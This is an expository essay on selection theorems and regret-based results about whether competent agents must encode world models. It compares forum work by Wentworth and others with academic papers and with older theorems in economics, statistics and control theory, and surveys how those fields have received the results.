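A model is recoverable if an observer can calculate it from the agent's choices, and required if an agent without its information must do worse. Bets at even odds require memory but don't let an observer recover the model, as the covered coin and the two lights show.

Recovery does imply that some information about the environment is necessary. Suppose a single policy met the conditions of the 2025 theorem in two buildings, one with a door that opens on 30% of pushes and one with a door that opens on 70%. The observer would extract the same estimate in both, and it would be wrong in at least one. So no single policy can meet the conditions in both buildings, and something, such as training, evolution or a designer, must have fitted a successful agent to its building.

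The theorem covers only agents that already know their environment. The robot has to choose its first turn before it has pushed the door, so a robot that learns quickly but starts with no knowledge of the building will fail at many of these goals. It may still be more useful in a new building than a robot that has memorized a different one. The theorem applies to the fast learner only once it has learned its environment.

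The proof leaves open what form the information takes. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts per goal, it uses about 100,000 either-or goals. A table could list the correct first turn for each goal, along with routes back to every state. An observer could extract all the transition probabilities from this table, although it contains no probabilities, because the observer's algorithm calculates them from the listed choices.

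A lookup table that covered every goal would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But none of these theorems assumes a limit on memory, so they don't rule out such a table.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and that the agent may not use it, for instance to plan. They also claim that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Model-free training methods don't build an explicit model of the environment. The theorem implies that such a method can produce a general agent only if it instils the information that a model would contain. It doesn't imply that the method will fail, or that the resulting agent will simulate anything before it acts.

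In a variant of the result, the agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model instead of the true environment. The same procedure then extracts the agent's model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it can't be evidence that agents do either.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have a more direct test. They look for activity that seems to represent part of the world, change it, and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circularity, because expecting consistent behaviour after such a change is close to assuming a causal world model. The warning applies when researchers assume the consistency. If they measure it, the network can fail the test, whereas tests of behaviour cannot rule out a lookup table that always gives the right response.

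*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a reason why performance alone might not lead an agent to use a world model. It considers agents that predict what would happen under each option and then choose one. The prediction is a function of information the agent already has, so it adds no evidence, and the agent can at best match the best rule that maps the same information directly to a choice. The theorem compares rules with the same information, not networks of the same size, so a model may still make a good rule easier to learn or reduce the memory needed to store it. A process that rewards only good choices would favour an agent with a model only for those reasons.

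## How academic fields have received the results

Machine-learning conferences have published several of the theorems about regret, and philosophers have debated coherence arguments in philosophy journals. Economists, statisticians and control theorists seem to have published nothing about the theorems that Wentworth and others posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, although those theorems draw heavily on their fields.

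### Publications and citations

The machine-learning papers have had the clearest success. Richens and Everitt (2024) presented their theorem, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They were motivated by an old hypothesis that general intelligence depends on causal reasoning. In 2025 they and two colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the theorem about varied goals at another leading conference. By February 2026 Cifuentes, Harwood's group and a team that included Richens had each posted an extension or a variation. Nayebi's paper appears in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. This is quick uptake for theoretical work, but few researchers are involved, and they mostly extend one another's results.

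Nayebi, who works at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken more from the forums than any other academic. Nayebi's paper has "selection theorems" in its title and credits Wentworth with the style of argument, but the only work of Wentworth's it cites is the 2021 proposal. It does not cite the Gooder Regulator theorem, the closest forum precedent for Nayebi's theorem about memory. It also does not cite Blackwell's comparison of experiments or the economists' theorems about which traders survive.

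In a parenthesis, Virgo and colleagues credit "blog posts" by Baez and Wentworth with noticing that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't establish what their paper's title claims. The theorem that Virgo and colleagues prove uses a different definition of a model and doesn't build on Wentworth's repair.

Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent could become general without learning a model, and presented the question as part of a dispute within AI. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal representations.

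Academic work has also influenced the selection theorems agenda. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* presents Richens and Everitt's theorem as part of that agenda. Its author wrote it during a fellowship run by Alex Altair, with comments from Altair and Harwood, who later wrote their own paper in academic form.

Some academic work fitted the program from the start. In a comment on *Selection Theorems*, Linda Linsefors pointed to a paper she had written with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They studied learning algorithms designed for problems where only the chosen action matters, applying them to problems where the outcome also depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses. Wentworth replied that this was "definitely a selection theorem".

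### A theorem that nobody submitted

The Gooder Regulator theorem has remained a forum post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. One commenter said they lacked the background to judge the mathematics but guessed that it was "probably" fairly trivial. They thought it rare for mathematics to reveal something so important about the world, and wanted somebody to turn the post into a paper.

Wentworth answered that he probably wouldn't do so soon. The theorem had been a side project, and he was more interested in when a regulator's model reflects a system's internal structure as well as its behaviour. He offered to help anyone who wanted to write the paper, and thought that applying the theorem to neural networks would require technical work as well as writing. The same reader then suggested using a grant to hire a co-author. Wentworth said the money would be easy to get but hiring people was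 a nuisance.

The lack of a response from statisticians or control theorists is weak evidence about the theorem's quality, because few of them read LessWrong and nobody has submitted the paper to a journal.

Another commenter asked whether control theorists had "just left a $100 bill on the ground for decades" by not making the repair themselves. The commenter suspected people had read the confident title, seen more than a thousand citations, and assumed somebody else had checked the proof. That may explain why people outside control theory cited the paper without noticing the flaw.

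More likely, control theorists didn't need to repair Conant and Ashby's theorem. By 1976 they had the internal model principle, with explicit assumptions and a conclusion that engineers could use. They also knew that a belief state was enough for optimal control. The repair would have mattered most to people who wanted to draw conclusions about brains.

The repair has had a modest but lasting influence on the forums. At least 25 later posts link to it, the most recent from December 2025. They include Harwood's extension to low entropy, *Natural Abstraction* and the exposition of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem.

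The wider program started slowly. Wentworth had advertised it as work that newcomers could join without much preparation, and expected that good enough theorems would solve most of the hardest parts of alignment. About two years later, Thomas Kwa commented on *Selection Theorems* that he had seen little research on them since, and that the work might be too hard for the field then. He still valued the post for the lesson that any argument about coherence should end in a claim about selection. Most of the theorems about regret came after Kwa's comment, mainly from machine-learning researchers.

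### Known theorems in new settings

The case that the forum theorems restate older ones is strong, and part of it comes from the forums themselves. *Natural Abstraction* studies a game in which an agent records a message about its situation and later acts on the message alone. The author acknowledges that economists and decision theorists already study exactly this game. The post ranks memories by replacing each one with the signal it carries about the system the agent cares about, and Blackwell's proof then carries over almost step by step. The author thought the results were original, apart from the theorems cited, but qualified this with "as far as I can tell".

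The toy coherence theorem is also closely related to earlier work in computer science and economics. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. They noted that a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies. Wentworth and Lorell ask when uniform values are the *only* ones that qualify. In the similar theory of revealed preference, economists infer a consumer's tastes from purchases. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker gave a condition for consistent purchases that excludes cycles of any length, including those that Wentworth and Lorell's definition of a reversal leaves out.

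Apart from its treatment of internal state, the subagents argument proves less than the economists' multi-utility theorem.

A theorem built from known parts can still be a contribution. Nayebi describes the paper's central inequality as an instance of a standard margin argument, set out by Peter Bartlett and colleagues in 2006, and relates the bets to an older literature on eliciting honest probabilities. The main step of the memory theorem takes only a few lines. If an agent can't tell apart two histories that call for opposite bets, its probabilities of betting wrong after the two histories add up to 1, and every wrong bet adds at least some minimum amount of regret.

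The conference published the paper even though a mathematician might set this as an exercise. Nayebi had explained which conclusions were new and how they differed from those of Richens and Everitt, of the control theorists, and of the literature on predictive states, which treats such states as *sufficient* for control. Nayebi claims to be first only in proving quantitative theorems that link average regret over structured families of tasks to the memory an agent needs when it sees only part of its environment. The Gooder Regulator theorem could support a similarly narrow claim, because it needs only one suitable task for each pair of posteriors.

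### An older question in a wider form

Defenders of the program can say that its main contribution is to ask which structures an agent must have. A proof that an optimal controller can use a belief state doesn't show whether an animal must have one, and Nayebi's introduction begins from this gap. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, praised *Selection Theorems* for giving a rigorous way to think about which kinds of agent training favours. She considered it one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to machine-learning systems.

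In 1970, before Wentworth, Conant and Ashby asked what a successful agent must contain. Francis and Wonham answered the question for linear controllers in 1976. Brooks argued that an agent may need no representation at all, and researchers in artificial life have built many systems that seem to support this. Virgo and colleagues set out to reconcile those systems with Conant and Ashby's claim.

Wentworth's version of the question is new in its breadth. It covers goals, beliefs and the connections between them, and it ties the answers to a selection process. Much of it has no answer yet. The published theorems have mostly answered the part about beliefs, and none of the theorems about regret shows that an agent must have a separate component for its goals or must search for plans.

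### Assumptions that real systems violate

The reviewer who compared selection theorems to results about sorting complained that the coherence theorems are irrelevant to the systems people care about. The theorems assume that preferences are complete, don't change over time, and don't depend on how the agent reached its present position. People and financial markets both violate these assumptions, yet the markets are hard to exploit. The reviewer proposed dropping the term "agent" and asking which properties any optimization process gives its products.

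Charlie Steiner raised a similar problem with Savage's theorem. Savage assumes a person can combine any two acts, taking one in some states of the world and the other in the rest, but human psychology limits which actions people consider. Wentworth replied that natural selection had produced those limits too, so a better theorem should explain them. He had already conceded that major problems in the assumptions of the existing coherence theorems are the main reason the theorems fail for real agents.

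Shah, whose objection to coherence arguments had started much of the debate, was more favourable to the program than some readers expected. He thought the theorems needed an extra assumption, such as the existence of a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake, and that such assumptions would quite probably hold for the AI systems people build. But he was more interested in studying particular ways of developing AI than in studying abstract agents.

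Richens and colleagues avoid this weakness by assuming competence instead of the classical axioms, which they note current AI agents don't satisfy. But the agent must be competent at a wide range of goals. Harwood and colleagues need only a single reward, but have to assume that the agent is exactly optimal. Each paper removes one unrealistic condition and accepts another. This is normal progress in mathematical theory, but the theorems' assumptions still differ somewhat from the properties of deployed AI systems.

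### When outsiders gave a verdict

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had outside academics and its own advisers review three papers on related work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It concluded that the institute had made limited progress on its research agenda, but still gave the institute $500,000. The following year, a prominent machine-learning researcher reviewed the institute's work on logical induction very favourably, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give it $3.75 million. Assessments therefore varied from one piece of work to another, and a single verdict on the whole field would have been wrong.

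In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines work closer to selection theorems, namely attempts to prove that AI agents are likely to seek power because power helps with most goals. Philosophers have responded to these theorems and to the coherence arguments, probably because both bear directly on whether advanced AI is dangerous. They have less reason to respond to a theorem about the smallest optimal memory.

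| Result | Nearest earlier work | What it adds | Academic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooder Regulator theorem (2021) | Minimal sufficient statistics, Blackwell's theorem | Memory must separate two posteriors if a single possible task depends on the difference | Virgo and colleagues cite the post, but only for its criticism of Conant and Ashby |
| Subagents argument (2019, revised 2023) | Multi-utility theorem | Internal state, a rule for unranked options, and later contracts | None apparent, though philosophers have debated the wider coherence argument |
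| Toy coherence theorem (2024) | Inverse reinforcement learning, revealed preference | A test for policies that are optimal only if all final states are equally good | None apparent |
| Regret-based theorems (2024–2026) | Belief states, predictive states | Necessary knowledge for agents that make mistakes, with limits on the error | Three conference papers and several extensions |

### What each field would probably ask for

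Nobody in the older fields seems to have said what would make the forum theorems count as an advance. The following is inferred from those fields' existing results.

An economist would probably want a model in which agents trade performance against memory. In his 2003 theory of rational inattention, Christopher Sims treats attention as a limited supply of mutual information and works out how people divide it. The Gooder Regulator theorem gives performance strict priority over storage, so it can't predict how much an agent would forget if remembering took more resources.

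The economist would also ask what the members of Wentworth and Lorell's committee know about one another. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about how much they value an item, no voluntary arrangement without outside money can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade. Committee members who can hide how strongly they object to an option might fail to agree on a contract for the same reason. They would then keep their vetoes, and the committee's preferences would stay incomplete.

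To a statistician, the obvious gap is that the Gooder Regulator theorem has no approximate version. Lucien Le Cam had proved one for Blackwell's theorem by 1964. In his version, if adding noise to one experiment can closely reproduce another, the first is at most slightly worse than the second for any decision with bounded losses, and the converse also holds. A similar result about memory would show how much an agent can blur its posteriors before its decisions get worse by a given amount.

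A statistician would also want tighter numbers from Nayebi, who acknowledges that one step of the proof is loose. With a margin of 0.25, that step allows nearly even bets up to 1.73 standard deviations from the expected number of successes. When there are many attempts, the true limit is about 0.67, based on the bell curve. In the earlier example with 10,000 attempts, using that limit would cut the part of the error due to nearly even bets from 0.0173 to about 0.007. The part due to the agent's regret would stay at 0.015.

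A control theorist would first ask for a version of the Gooder Regulator theorem that covers both feedback and random disturbances. The theorem by Virgo and colleagues covers feedback but not random disturbances. They would also want to know which designs the theorem rules out. For example, the internal model principle implies that a controller without an integrator can't remove the error from every constant disturbance if the equipment differs slightly from its specification. Engineers can't yet get comparable advice from any of the forum theorems.

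A machine-learning researcher would want experiments on large trained systems. Nayebi suggests that bets against lottery tickets could reveal the predictions of frontier agents in open-ended settings. For example, researchers could ask a coding agent to choose between a bet that its latest change will pass the project's tests and a lottery ticket, with the ticket's chance of winning varied from 5% to 95%. They could then compare the chance at which the agent switches to the ticket with how often such changes pass. An agent might write excellent code and still choose badly between the bet and the ticket, because nobody had trained it to bet. Nayebi's theorem assumes skill at the bets themselves, so it would then imply little about what that agent knows.
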